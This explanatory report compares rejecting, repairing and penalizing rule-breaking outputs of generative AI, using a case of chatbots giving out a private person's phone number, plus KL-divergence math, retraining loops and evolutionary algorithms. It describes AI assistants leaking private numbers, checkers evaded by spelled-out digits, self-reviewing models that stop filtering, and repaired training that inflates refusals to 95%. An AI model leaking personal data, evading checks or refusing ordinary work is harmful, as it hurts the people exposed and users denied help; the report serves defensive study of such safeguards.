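# Rejecting, repairing or penalizing unsafe outputs in generative AI

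## Three ways to handle an output that breaks a rule

Most generative AI systems have rules about what they may output. For example, generated code has to parse, and a chatbot should not give out instructions for a weapon or a stranger's home address. A system that checks its outputs against a rule also needs a policy for those that fail. There are three basic options: discard the output (rejection), edit it until it passes (repair), or keep it but lower its score (penalty). The names come from evolutionary computing, a family of search methods modelled on natural selection, whose designers had to make the same choice.

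The choice of method determines what a user receives. It can also affect the outputs of later models, because developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones.

In this report, the generator is the model or search process that proposes outputs, and each proposal, whole or partial, is a candidate. The constraint is the rule a candidate must satisfy. The checker is the parser, classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) or second language model that tests whether a candidate satisfies the constraint.

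### A phone number in a draft reply

In August 2026 a woman angry about a late order from an online pharmacy sent a WhatsApp message to Fernando, a Spanish engineer with no connection to the pharmacy. Google's Gemini Flash model had given her his private number as the pharmacy's. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono...*, counts at least eight such calls and messages by October, including one about a shipment of mangoes in Toledo. Of the cases Fernando could trace, most came from Gemini Flash and one from OpenAI's ChatGPT. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a similar mistake, in which Meta's assistant gave a private person's number to someone who wanted to contact a train company.

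Suppose the pharmacy customer's assistant had a checker, and the constraint was that no reply may contain a private person's phone number.

Under rejection, the system throws the draft away. It can then generate another draft or send a refusal. Generating another takes more computing time and may not help. If the wrong number is the model's most likely answer, the next ten drafts may well contain it too.

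Under repair, the system cuts the digits and keeps the rest. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, does the detection by labelling personal data in a text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the surrounding system then handles the labelled words, for example by masking them, replacing them or sending them to a human reviewer. In the model card's demonstration, labelled placeholders replace the name, address and phone number in a sentence. *CTIGuardian* (2025) describes a more ambitious redactor, which rewrites the reply so that it reads naturally and the cut doesn't show. For the pharmacy customer, the simpler version is arguably better, because she can see that the number is missing and look for it elsewhere.

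A penalty lowers a draft's score without changing its text. During training, a scoring system rates the model's drafts and deducts points from the one with Fernando's number, which makes the model less likely to write similar drafts. Penalties can also work after training. A system can generate several drafts, deduct points from any that fail the check, and send the one with the highest score. A draft that fails the check can still be sent if the others score even lower.

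### How a language model writes, and how training changes it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a phone number comes out a few digits at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a language model this way. Resampling works only because the draw is random, so the same question can produce the phone number in one draft and leave it out of the next.

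Pretraining sets a model's initial probabilities by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base had to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It correctly produced George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders.

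Phone numbers in the pretraining text can resurface too. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) cites research on data extraction which found that what goes into a model, or into a dataset for tuning it, can come back out. An assistant can also find phone numbers by searching. When the journalist Matt Novak asked ChatGPT for his own number, it gave a real one that was several years out of date. Novak (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that it probably came from a PDF of an old public-records request that the assistant found by searching. Cleaning the training data doesn't stop an assistant from giving out a number it looks up.

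Instruction fine-tuning comes next. It continues next-token training on examples of good replies, so that the model learns to answer prompts rather than just continue text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own replies and an algorithm raises the probability of those that receive a high reward. People cannot score millions of replies by hand, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of replies and train a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also presents the reward model as a way to reduce the amount of human judgment needed. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a term that grows as the model drifts from its fine-tuned starting point. This term is also a penalty, but it applies to any drift, whether or not a reply breaks a rule.

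### Where a check can act

A checker can work at four points in this sequence: the training data, the reward, the decoding step (where the model samples a reply token by token) and the finished output. These points differ in how much information the checker has.

A check on training data runs before the model has received any prompts. It would find Fernando's number, if at all, in an original document, perhaps one where the number appeared legitimately. A check inside the reward evaluates complete drafts, but only for prompts that the developers thought to include in training. A check during decoding has only part of a reply, so it may have to act on the third digit of a number before the rest has been generated. The final check has the most information of the four, since it can use both the whole reply and the user's question, but it runs too late to influence how the model wrote the draft.

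Some systems also check the prompt and refuse suspicious requests before the model runs. *CTIGuardian* pairs such a check with the redactor because harmless-looking prompts extracted sensitive information from models in its experiments. The pharmacy customer's question was also harmless.

### Changing the release and changing the model

If a model writes Fernando's number in 5 of every 100 drafts about the pharmacy, a perfect filter on the finished output stops every leak. The model still writes the number just as often, so anyone who runs it without the filter gets the leaks back. A penalty during training targets the rate itself and may reduce it to 1 in 100, or to something too small to measure, but rarely to a guaranteed zero.

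Rejection can change the model or leave it unchanged, depending on what happens to the outputs that are kept. Lambert describes two procedures in which the model writes several replies to a prompt and a reward model scores them. In best-of-N sampling, the system sends the top reply to the user without changing the model. In rejection sampling, developers fine-tune the model on the top replies, which changes its output probabilities.

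A filter on a model's outputs also shapes what later models learn if someone trains on the outputs that passed. Developers can do this deliberately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude generates responses in line with its written principles, and rankings of possible responses, that can be used to train later versions. Developers can also reuse outputs that were stored for other reasons. *Redacting Personal Data* notes that well-run company deployments store prompts and responses for debugging and evaluation. Those stored responses are a convenient dataset for the next round of tuning, but using them would train the next model to write any placeholders a redactor inserted and would include any private numbers the checker missed among the approved examples.

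Training can also change a model's behaviour in situations that an output filter doesn't cover. Researchers at Anthropic trained Claude on a small set of chat transcripts in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas. The rate of misbehaviour fell to zero in a different test, where the model faced a dilemma itself and had to act by calling software tools. A filter on the chat outputs would not have affected those tool calls. However, if the training examples contain a mistake, its effects can also carry over to other situations and do harm.

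### Hard rules, soft rules and wrong verdicts

A hard constraint allows no violations, while a soft constraint penalizes them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses both kinds. It sets a small number of "bright lines" for catastrophic cases and leaves the model to weigh everything else by judgment within those lines. The phone-number rule could be either hard or soft. As a hard rule, it would stop an assistant from formatting a letter that contains the user's own number. As a soft rule, it would allow that letter but would occasionally also allow a more harmful output.

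Either kind is only as good as its checker. The checker can flag an acceptable candidate, such as a reply with a hospital's public switchboard number (a false positive), or pass one that breaks the rule (a false negative). Two standard measures of these errors are recall, the share of real violations that the checker catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

The simplest checkers match patterns. *CanaryBench* (2026) prints a phone-number checker from its starter kit that looks for an optional country code followed by groups of three, three and four digits, and replaces any match with a placeholder. It misses a nine-digit Spanish phone number written without its country code, because the number is too short, and it replaces a ten-digit order number by mistake.

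Privacy Filter does much better because it uses the surrounding words, but that makes it depend on them. On a large synthetic benchmark, it found 98% of the personal data. De Bourcy and colleagues also built a stress test of simple English examples. The filter caught 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the phrase came after it, and 32% when there was no phrase. Precision for phone numbers stayed above 0.9 in all three cases. However, every example in the test contained personal data, so this is weak evidence of the filter's precision in ordinary traffic, where many phone numbers belong to shops and clinics.

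Users of the filter can set it to catch more violations with more false alarms, or fewer of both. The right setting depends on what happens after a flag. Under repair, a false positive removes one phone number from the reply, while under rejection the reader loses the whole reply. In training, a false positive affects the model's later behaviour, since a model penalized for giving out hospital switchboard numbers will tend to stop doing so. False negatives also have more lasting effects in training. A missed number in a released reply harms one person once, but if the filter misses a number during training, the leak goes unpenalized and the model may learn to repeat it.

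### Why "unsafe" is harder to check than "ungrammatical"

A parser can determine whether a line of code is well formed from its characters and the grammar of the language, and any two correct parsers will agree. Whether a piece of text violates privacy also depends on context. The same phone number is a problem in a medical record but not in a public directory. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests this distinction using 200 documents in which annotators marked some items as sensitive in any setting and others as sensitive only in some contexts. When 85 people redacted documents from the set, they agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the always-sensitive items and 94.1% of the safe text, but on only 47.7% of the context-dependent items.

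More capable checkers help with part of this. On the benchmark's score, where 1 is perfect, Privacy Filter reached 0.58, and frontier language models with software tools averaged 0.71. On the 48 documents from the human study, those larger models scored 0.81, slightly above the people's 0.77. But in most documents the score gives no credit for redacting context-dependent items, because people disagree about them, so no checker could satisfy every user on those items.

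Fernando's case is even harder, for a different reason. The reply presented the number as a pharmacy's contact. Privacy Filter's label covers numbers associated with a private person, but nothing in such a reply links the number to one. A checker would need to know whose number it was, and the text doesn't contain that information.

People also try to get around safety checks, which they rarely do with a grammar. In another test by de Bourcy and colleagues, the filter's recall was 67% when digits were spelled out as words.

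### Masking and refusal

Two common techniques don't fit neatly under any one of the three headings. The first, masking, sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero before the model draws one. It resembles rejection because it rules out forbidden continuations, though no complete draft is discarded. It also resembles repair, because a reply that has already got as far as "you can reach the pharmacy at" now has to end some other way. *Real Evaluations Tractability using Continuous Goal-Directed Actions in Smart City Applications* (Fernandez-Fernandez, Victores and colleagues, 2018) lists a counterpart in evolutionary computing, a separate strategy of adjusting the search so that it only produces valid candidates. The second technique, which the paper also describes, is the "death penalty", an infinite penalty for breaking a rule, which has the same effect as rejection.

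A refusal replaces the draft with a stock sentence. This is a rejection of the draft, but from the user's side it can also be seen as a repair that replaces all of the text. Often there is no bad draft, because training has made a refusal the model's most likely reply. When Novak asked several assistants for the same phone number, Claude refused, and so did xAI's Grok, even after pleas that it was a matter of life and death. Novak could not have known from those replies whether a filter had caught a draft containing the number or the model had never written one.

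## What each method does to the distribution of outputs

For each prompt, a generator assigns a probability to every output it could produce. A generator with only four possible outputs is enough to show how rejection, repair and penalties change those probabilities in different ways. Outputs A and B are safe, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Outputs C and D are unsafe, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. In the pharmacy case, A might be a link to the shop's website and B an admission that the assistant doesn't have the number, while C and D might be replies that contain Fernando's number.

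### Three formulas

Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces output x, and q(x) the probability of x after the system has handled the unsafe outputs. The total probability of the safe outputs under p, written p(safe), is 0.6 in this example.

If the system rejects failures and draws again until something passes, then

q(x) = p(x) / p(safe) for safe outputs, and 0 for unsafe ones.

Rejection produces the conditional distribution, which restricts the generator's probabilities to passing outputs and rescales them to sum to one. If the only passing outputs are A, with probability 0.5, and B, with probability 0.1, A rises to 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and B to 0.17. Both grow by the same factor, so A is still five times as likely as B.

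Repair needs a rule R that turns each unsafe output into a safe one and leaves safe outputs alone. Each output keeps its old probability and gains that of every output that R turns into it:

q(x) = the sum of p(y) over all outputs y for which R(y) = x.

Suppose a model produces the safe outputs A and B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, and the unsafe outputs C and D with a combined probability of 0.4. If a repair function R turns both C and D into B, the probability of B rises to 0.5 and that of A stays at 0.5. B was a fifth as likely as A before the repair and is equally likely after it.

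A penalty needs a cost c(x), here 0 for safe outputs and 1 for unsafe ones, and a strength λ:

q(x) = p(x) × exp(−λc(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the results sum to one. With λ = 2, the factor on C and D is exp(−2), about 0.14. After rescaling, A has 0.76, B 0.15, C 0.06 and D 0.02, which leaves about 8% of outputs unsafe.

A penalty therefore gives the same distribution as a filter that misses some unsafe outputs. For example, the outputs of a checker that kept every safe output and a random 14% of the unsafe ones would match the distribution under the λ = 2 penalty. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) uses a formula that covers both cases, q(x) = p(x)r(x)/Z, where r(x) is the probability that the checker accepts x. Repair doesn't fit this formula because it moves probability between outputs, so it can deliver text that the generator would almost never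 have written, such as a reply with a labelled placeholder where the phone number was.

### The cost of drawing again

Each draw in the example passes with probability 0.6, so rejection takes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, draws on average. In general, the average is 1/p(safe). The number of draws has no upper limit, and the first five all fail about 1% of the time. A system that stops after five failures and sends a refusal is using repair in those cases and rejection the rest of the time.

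Rejection takes too many draws to be practical when the generator rarely satisfies the constraint. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked a small Llama model for test files for the SQLite database engine and checked them against a grammar. Only 2 of 500 samples passed, or about one valid file per 250 draws. The files that passed followed the conditional distribution exactly. Masking produces a valid file on the first attempt but distorts the probabilities.

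The overall pass rate can also hide how many drafts a system has to generate. Suppose half of the prompts always get a safe draft and the other half get one 20% of the time. The pass rate is 60%, but a system that redraws until it gets a safe draft needs an average of (1 + 5)/2 = 3 draws per prompt. A system that discards failures without redrawing avoids the extra draws but changes its mix of prompts, so five-sixths of the surviving outputs answer the easy half. This change hardly matters for a single user, but it does matter if the surviving outputs become training data.

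### How far each method moves the generator

The standard measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = the sum over all x of q(x) × ln(q(x)/p(x)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a method moves the distribution of outputs. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. The result is zero if the distribution hasn't changed and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

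Rejection makes every surviving output 1/0.6 times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. Repair into B leaves A's probability unchanged, so A contributes nothing to the divergence. B becomes five times as likely, with a new probability of 0.5, so the divergence is 0.5 × ln 5, or 0.80 nats.

| | A (safe) | B (safe) | C (unsafe) | D (unsafe) | KL from original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
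| Original | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Rejection | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Repair into B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

No method that removes every unsafe output can do better than 0.51. On the safe outputs, p is just the rejection distribution multiplied by p(safe). For any q that contains only safe outputs, the divergence therefore splits into two parts:

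KL(q‖p) = ln(1/p(safe)) + KL(q‖rejection distribution).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when q is the rejection distribution. For the repair into B, the two parts are 0.51 and 0.29. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this result for language models and connects it to 1975 work by the information theorist Imre Csiszár.

A small divergence isn't always good, because it only measures closeness to the generator's own proportions. If B is the more honest reply and the generator produces it too rarely, the even split may be an improvement. The divergence also depends heavily on the repair rule. Turning C and D into A gives a divergence of only 0.53 nats, while turning them into a placeholder reply that the model produces one time in a million gives about 5.2. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(p‖q), which is infinite for any method that removes an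 output completely.

The penalty changes the output distribution least, but it leaves 8% of outputs unsafe. Its formula gives the distribution that minimizes the sum of the divergence and λ times the unsafe share. At λ = 2 that sum is 0.42 for the penalty and 0.51 for rejection, so removing the remaining unsafe outputs would increase the divergence by more than it reduced the penalty term. With a larger λ, the unsafe share falls to 0.4% at λ = 5 and 0.003% at λ = 10, while A and B approach their probabilities under rejection, 0.83 and 0.17. This is why the "death penalty" of evolutionary computing has the same effect as rejection.

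### Penalties as Bayesian updates

The penalty formula also describes the goal of reinforcement learning when the objective penalizes drift from a reference model, normally the starting one. The penalty is usually β times the KL divergence from that model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model under this objective has probabilities proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β), where p is the reference model and r(x) is now the reward before this penalty. Setting r(x) to −c(x) and β to 1/λ gives the penalty formula.

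Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, the reward supplies the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated belief, or posterior. For a hard constraint, the evidence is that the output is safe, and conditioning on it gives a safe output x the probability p(x)/p(safe). In one of their examples, a dialogue system must never curse. The ideal version gives replies with curses zero probability and keeps the relative probabilities of all other replies.

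This depends on the KL term. Without it, every distribution that contains only safe outputs gets the same maximum reward, including one that produces A every time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* notes that KL-regularized training singles out the conditional distribution only in the limit. As β, the weight on the KL term, shrinks towards zero, the ideal model approaches the distribution that rejection produces, but at exactly zero nothing in the objective keeps the model from dropping B.

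Even with the KL term, B does not become more likely relative to A. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that two outputs with equal rewards keep their original odds at every value of β, so rare good outputs stay rare. They propose adding reward to good outputs that the reference model seldom produces. This would make A and B equally likely, much as the repair into B did.

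### Retraining on the results

So far the generator has changed at most once. Suppose developers instead train a new model on the outputs that passed the check, sample from that model, check the samples and train again. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each new model exactly reproduces the proportions of its training data and that the checker never changes.

With a perfect checker, the new model produces only A and B after one round of rejection. All of its outputs then pass, so later rounds change nothing. But if the checker wrongly rejects each B with probability 0.2, B becomes rarer every round. The odds of B against A start at 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and are multiplied by 0.8 each round. After ten rounds they are 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.02, so B makes up about 2% of outputs, compared with 17% under a perfect checker. Song and colleagues give the general rule that probability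 concentrates on the outputs with the highest acceptance rate.

The same rule applies to violations that the checker misses. If the checker always catches C but never D, D's share rises from 10% to 15% in the first round, because C disappears and B shrinks, and it exceeds 16% by the tenth. If the checker misses a violation only some of the time, retraining eventually removes it, as long as safe outputs pass more often than the violation does.

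B keeps shrinking only if the error keeps recurring. Suppose B stands for many similar replies, and the checker always rejects the same fifth of them. With exact learning, those replies disappear after the first round, so the odds fall once, to 0.16, and stay there. The odds keep falling if the verdicts are partly random, as a human reviewer's might be, or if the new model generalizes from the surviving replies and writes the rejected ones again. Real models do generalize, so in practice the odds probably keep falling.

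**Repair.** With a perfect checker, the distribution also stops changing after one round of repair, at 50% A and 50% B. If the checker makes errors, repair shifts the distribution faster than rejection does. Suppose the checker wrongly flags 20% of A each round, and the repair rule turns those outputs into B. After ten rounds, A has fallen from 50% to 5%. Rejection with the same error rate would leave A at 35%, because rescaling returns part of the lost probability to A, while this repair rule gives all of it to B. If B is a stock refusal, a model that originally refused 10% of the time now refuses 95% of the time.

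A system can repair a text repeatedly without retraining by passing it through the same rewriting model many times. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the effects of retraining and notes that repeated rewriting can even increase the diversity of sentences.

**Penalties.** The effect of repeated penalties depends on the reference model. If developers measure drift from the original model in every round, the ideal result is the same each time and 8% of outputs stay unsafe. If they reset the reference to the latest model, each round multiplies the unsafe probabilities by another exp(−2) before rescaling, so the unsafe share falls to 8%, then 1.2%, then 0.2%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that i rounds with resets give the same ideal model as using β/i with the original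 reference.

Developers may reset the reference for reasons unrelated to safety. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reset it because the KL term could dominate training and leave the model barely improving. But repeated resets compound the effects of the whole reward, including its mistakes. If the cost function gives B just a tenth of the penalty for a violation, each round multiplies B's odds by exp(−0.2), or 0.82, which is almost as damaging to B as the 20% false rejection rate. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that, when the reference moves every round, small updates can add up to a large departure from the original model.

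People can create the same effect by choosing what they like. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per prompt, users enlarge their favourite, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models repeated training on such choices. When users choose among very many candidates, t rounds are equivalent to one round of KL-regularized training with β = 1/t. With only four candidates, the shift is slower because no picture's probability can grow more than fourfold in a round. In both cases, the model eventually produces only the pictures with the highest reward.

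Ferbach and colleagues also found that mixing original data into every round limits how far the model drifts, while the average reward still improves. In the running example, suppose half of each training set comes from a clean source with 83% A and 17% B. With the same 20% false rejection rate, B settles at about 14% of outputs.

### How finite samples lose rare outputs

A real training set is a finite sample, so a rare output can be missing from it by chance. After the ten rounds of rejection above, B has a probability of 2.1%, and a sample of 100 outputs has a 12% chance of containing no B. A model that exactly matched a sample without B would give B a probability of zero, and later rounds could not bring it back. With 10,000 outputs, the chance of missing B is negligible.

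Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how quickly this happens without a filter. A word that occurs m times in the original data has at least a 1 − exp(−m/k) chance of surviving k rounds. Over ten rounds, that bound is 63% for a word with ten occurrences and above 99.99% for one with a hundred. Chance alone is therefore slow to eliminate anything that was reasonably common at the start, at least in their simple models of word frequencies. A biased checker, by contrast, shrinks B every round however large the sample is, so more data only postpones B's disappearance.

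### When learning is not exact

Song and colleagues tested the retraining loop on four code-writing models for five rounds. In each round they kept 5,000 generated programs and fine-tuned the model on them. On the HumanEval+ set of Python problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B initially produced a correct program 37% of the time. This fell to 4% with no filter and to 10% with a filter that kept only programs that compile.

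If the model learned exactly from the filtered programs, the compile filter could not have made it worse. Every correct program compiles, so discarding those that don't can only raise the proportion of correct ones. The damage must come from the training step, where the model learns imperfectly from a limited set of its own programs. The filter reduced the damage in this case, but every model still ended below its starting point with every filter tested.

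The training method affects which outputs an imperfect model keeps. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training a model toward the conditional distribution. Fine-tuning on accepted outputs heavily penalizes the model for missing any part of this target, so the model tends to cover all the safe outputs but may keep some unsafe ones. Reinforcement learning penalizes the model for putting probability outside the target, but only lightly for missing outputs inside it. In the example, an imperfectly fine-tuned model might still produce some C, while a model trained by reinforcement learning might drop B.

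Kruszewski and colleagues measured these gaps on 200 test problems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a KL term beat the original model when each had one attempt per problem. By 16 attempts the original had overtaken it, because its proofs were more varied. On one problem they examined closely, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

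Reference resets also depart from the simple theory. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i. Both have the same ideal model, but resets worked better in practice. The formulas describe where training would end if it converged. When it doesn't converge, the result also depends on the path training takes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly relies on the Bayesian view only if the theory holds in practice, and notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early.

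### When the checker is biased or changes

A checker that depends on the generator can stop filtering. If it accepts everything the generator is likely to write at the same rate, that rate cancels out of the formula and q equals p. Song and colleagues saw signs of this when they had models score their own programs. By the fifth round, 32% of the programs that the Qwen model approved ran successfully, compared with 33% without review. Self-review still gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, but in the clearest failure, approval scores rose while correctness fell.

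A checker that closely matches a trustworthy reviewer can still distort the distribution of outputs when few outputs pass. Song and colleagues prove that if the two acceptance probabilities never differ by more than ε, the resulting output probabilities differ in total by at most 2ε divided by the reviewer's overall acceptance rate. With ε at 0.03, that limit is 0.1 when the reviewer accepts 60% of outputs and 1 when it accepts 6%. An attacker can also corrupt the signal directly by altering preference comparisons before a reward model learns from them, as in the loop modeled in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025).

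A fixed outside checker avoids drift but can still be biased. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed this in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* for linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers from noisy data. Filtering generated data can improve the estimate at first by removing noise. Over many rounds, however, the model's estimate converges on the checker's, whether or not the checker's is right. A stricter checker speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the final estimate.

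Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the outputs that a checker rated best. With a checker trained on 60,000 real images, the generator came close to one trained on all 60,000, scoring 21.2 against 17.6 on a measure of image quality where lower is better. With weaker checkers, it stopped improving early or got worse. The strong checker still rejected too many of the forms that were hard for the generator to draw, which is what happened to B in the example. To stop the easiest digits from dominating the training set, Yi and colleagues kept the top 10% of images for each digit instead of the top 10% overall.

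## Constraint handling in evolutionary computing

An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of candidates over many rounds, called generations. Suppose an engineer uses one to design a light steel beam, and each candidate is a set of dimensions. In the evaluation step, the algorithm gives every candidate a score, called its fitness, which is higher for lighter beams. In the selection step, it picks candidates to be parents, favouring those with higher fitness. In the variation step, it makes new candidates by combining parts of two parents (crossover) and by making small random changes (mutation). The new candidates replace some or all of the old ones, and the cycle repeats until the allotted computing time runs out.

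Nothing in this cycle stops the beam from becoming too thin to carry its load. Researchers call a candidate feasible if it satisfies the constraints and infeasible otherwise. Crossover and mutation ignore constraints, so two feasible parents can easily have an infeasible child. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, points out that evolutionary algorithms are unconstrained procedures, so the designer has to find a way to build the constraints in.

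As in the retraining loop described earlier, the candidates that survive one round determine what the next round produces. How the algorithm handles an infeasible candidate therefore also affects what the search can find later.

### The death penalty

The death penalty method discards every infeasible candidate, so only feasible ones can become parents. Michalewicz (1995), in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, considers this reasonable when the feasible region is convex and makes up a fairly large part of the search space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it lies entirely within it.

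When feasible candidates are rare, rejecting infeasible ones can leave the search with nothing to start from. If 0.5% of the search space is feasible, a random starting population of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no feasible candidate, which leaves no parents to select. Michalewicz reports tests on five numerical problems with feasible shares between 0% and 0.5%. (A problem with a share of 0% can still have solutions. For example, the pairs of numbers that sum to exactly 10 form a line, which has no area.) Rejection did worse than the alternatives, even though it had the advantage of a feasible starting population.

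Rejection can also trap a search in one part of the feasible region. Suppose x must lie either between 0 and 3 or between 7 and 10, the best value is 9, and a mutation changes x by at most 3. A population that starts below 3 can't reach 9 by mutation, because it would have to cross the gap between 3 and 7, where the death penalty removes every candidate. If a candidate at 5 survived for one generation, its children could land at 7 or 8.

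Rejection does much better when each variable has only a lower and an upper bound. The feasible region is then a single box with no gaps to cross. *The importance of being constrained* (Kononova, Vermetten et al., 2022) reviews several comparisons of methods for this case. In one, redrawing the parents until the child landed inside the box gave the best results. In another, which covered many variants of one algorithm, redrawing was most often the best method, although no method was best for every variant.

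Redrawing takes more attempts as the number of variables grows. If each of n variables independently leaves its range with probability p, the candidate is infeasible with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Infeasibility and structural bias in Differential Evolution* (Caraffini, Kononova and Corne, 2019) applies this to 100 variables, where a p of 4.5% makes about 99% of candidates infeasible. By the 1/p(safe) formula, each feasible candidate would take about 100 draws.

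### Lamarckian and Baldwinian repair

The knapsack problem is a standard test for repair. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In this small example, the limit is 10.

| Item | Weight | Value | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |

The algorithm writes each candidate as a string of bits, one per item, so 111 means all three items are in the knapsack. That candidate weighs 16. A greedy repair removes the item with the lowest value per unit of weight and repeats until the rest fits. It removes C, which leaves a weight of 11, and then B. The result is 100, item A alone, with a value of 12. The best solution is 011, items B and C, which weigh exactly 10 and are worth 17.

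Lamarckian repair writes the corrected string, 100, back into the population. The name refers to Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Baldwinian repair, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, uses the corrected string only to compute a score, so the population keeps 111, with a fitness of 12.

The difference appears at the next mutation. Flipping the first bit of 111 gives 011, the best solution, in one step. Flipping the first bit of 100 gives an empty knapsack, and flipping either other bit gives an overweight pair that the repair turns back into 100. Under Lamarckian repair, one-bit mutations therefore can't lead from 100 to anything better. Larger mutations or crossover still could, but the repair has discarded the information that B and C were worth considering. A similar loss can occur when a neural network learns from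 repaired outputs.

Ishibuchi, Kaige and Narukawa (2005), in *Comparison between Lamarckian and Baldwinian Repair on Multiobjective 0/1 Knapsack Problems*, compared the two on a much larger problem with 500 items and two knapsacks. Every chosen item goes into both knapsacks, with a different weight and value in each, so the aim is to find a range of good trade-offs between the two total values. They ran a population of 200 for 500 generations and repeated each experiment 30 times. They measured the average distance from the solutions found to the nearest true best trade-off, which they knew for this problem. When repair removed items in a fixed order, the distance was 324 under Lamarckian repair and 239 under Baldwinian. When the order varied randomly between candidates, it was 155 under Lamarckian repair and 100 under Baldwinian. Baldwinian repair also did better on a second measure, which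 reflects how well the solutions cover the range of trade-offs.

Removal order mattered even more than write-back policy, since Lamarckian repair with a random order (155) easily beat Baldwinian repair with a fixed order (239). A random order spreads out candidates that a fixed order would all push in much the same direction.

With the fixed removal order, the Baldwinian populations contained no feasible candidates after the third generation, and in the long run each candidate carried about 60 items too many. This did not harm the results, because the algorithm scored each candidate on its repaired version. Ishibuchi and colleagues write that they could not clearly explain why Baldwinian repair did better. The three-item example suggests that the surplus items may help by serving as a reserve for when a mutation makes room.

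A designer can also mix the two by writing back a random share of the repaired candidates. In the early 1990s, Orvosh and Davis tested this on three combinatorial problems, in which the task is to choose or arrange discrete items, and found that writing back 5% worked better than writing back none or all of them. Other researchers settled on 20% for problems with continuous variables, or reported good results at both 20% and 40%. In the knapsack experiments of Ishibuchi and colleagues, results got worse as the share rose from 0% towards 100%. But when they ran 500 repetitions at shares between 0% and 20%, about 5% gave slightly better coverage of trade-offs than no write-back. According to these studies, writing back everything is usually a mistake, but the best share seems to depend on the problem.

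### Putting a price on violations

A penalty keeps the infeasible candidate and lowers its fitness:

score = f(x) − λ × violation,

where f(x) is the quantity to maximize and λ sets the price. Suppose the task is to maximize x subject to x being at most 10, and the violation is the amount by which x exceeds 10. Above 10, each extra unit of x adds one point and costs λ points. With λ = 0.5, x = 10 scores 10 and x = 20 scores 15, so the search heads for the largest violation that the range of x allows. With λ = 1, every value from 10 upwards scores 10. With λ = 2, x = 20 scores 0, and the best candidate is x = 10, as intended.

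In the four-output example earlier, a larger λ reduced the unsafe share gradually, because the system still sampled every output in proportion to its probability. An evolutionary search looks for the highest score, so a λ below the threshold can make the final answer infeasible. The threshold is 1 here only because the objective is simple. For a steel beam, λ would have to convert missing strength into kilograms, and the designer rarely knows the right conversion rate in advance.

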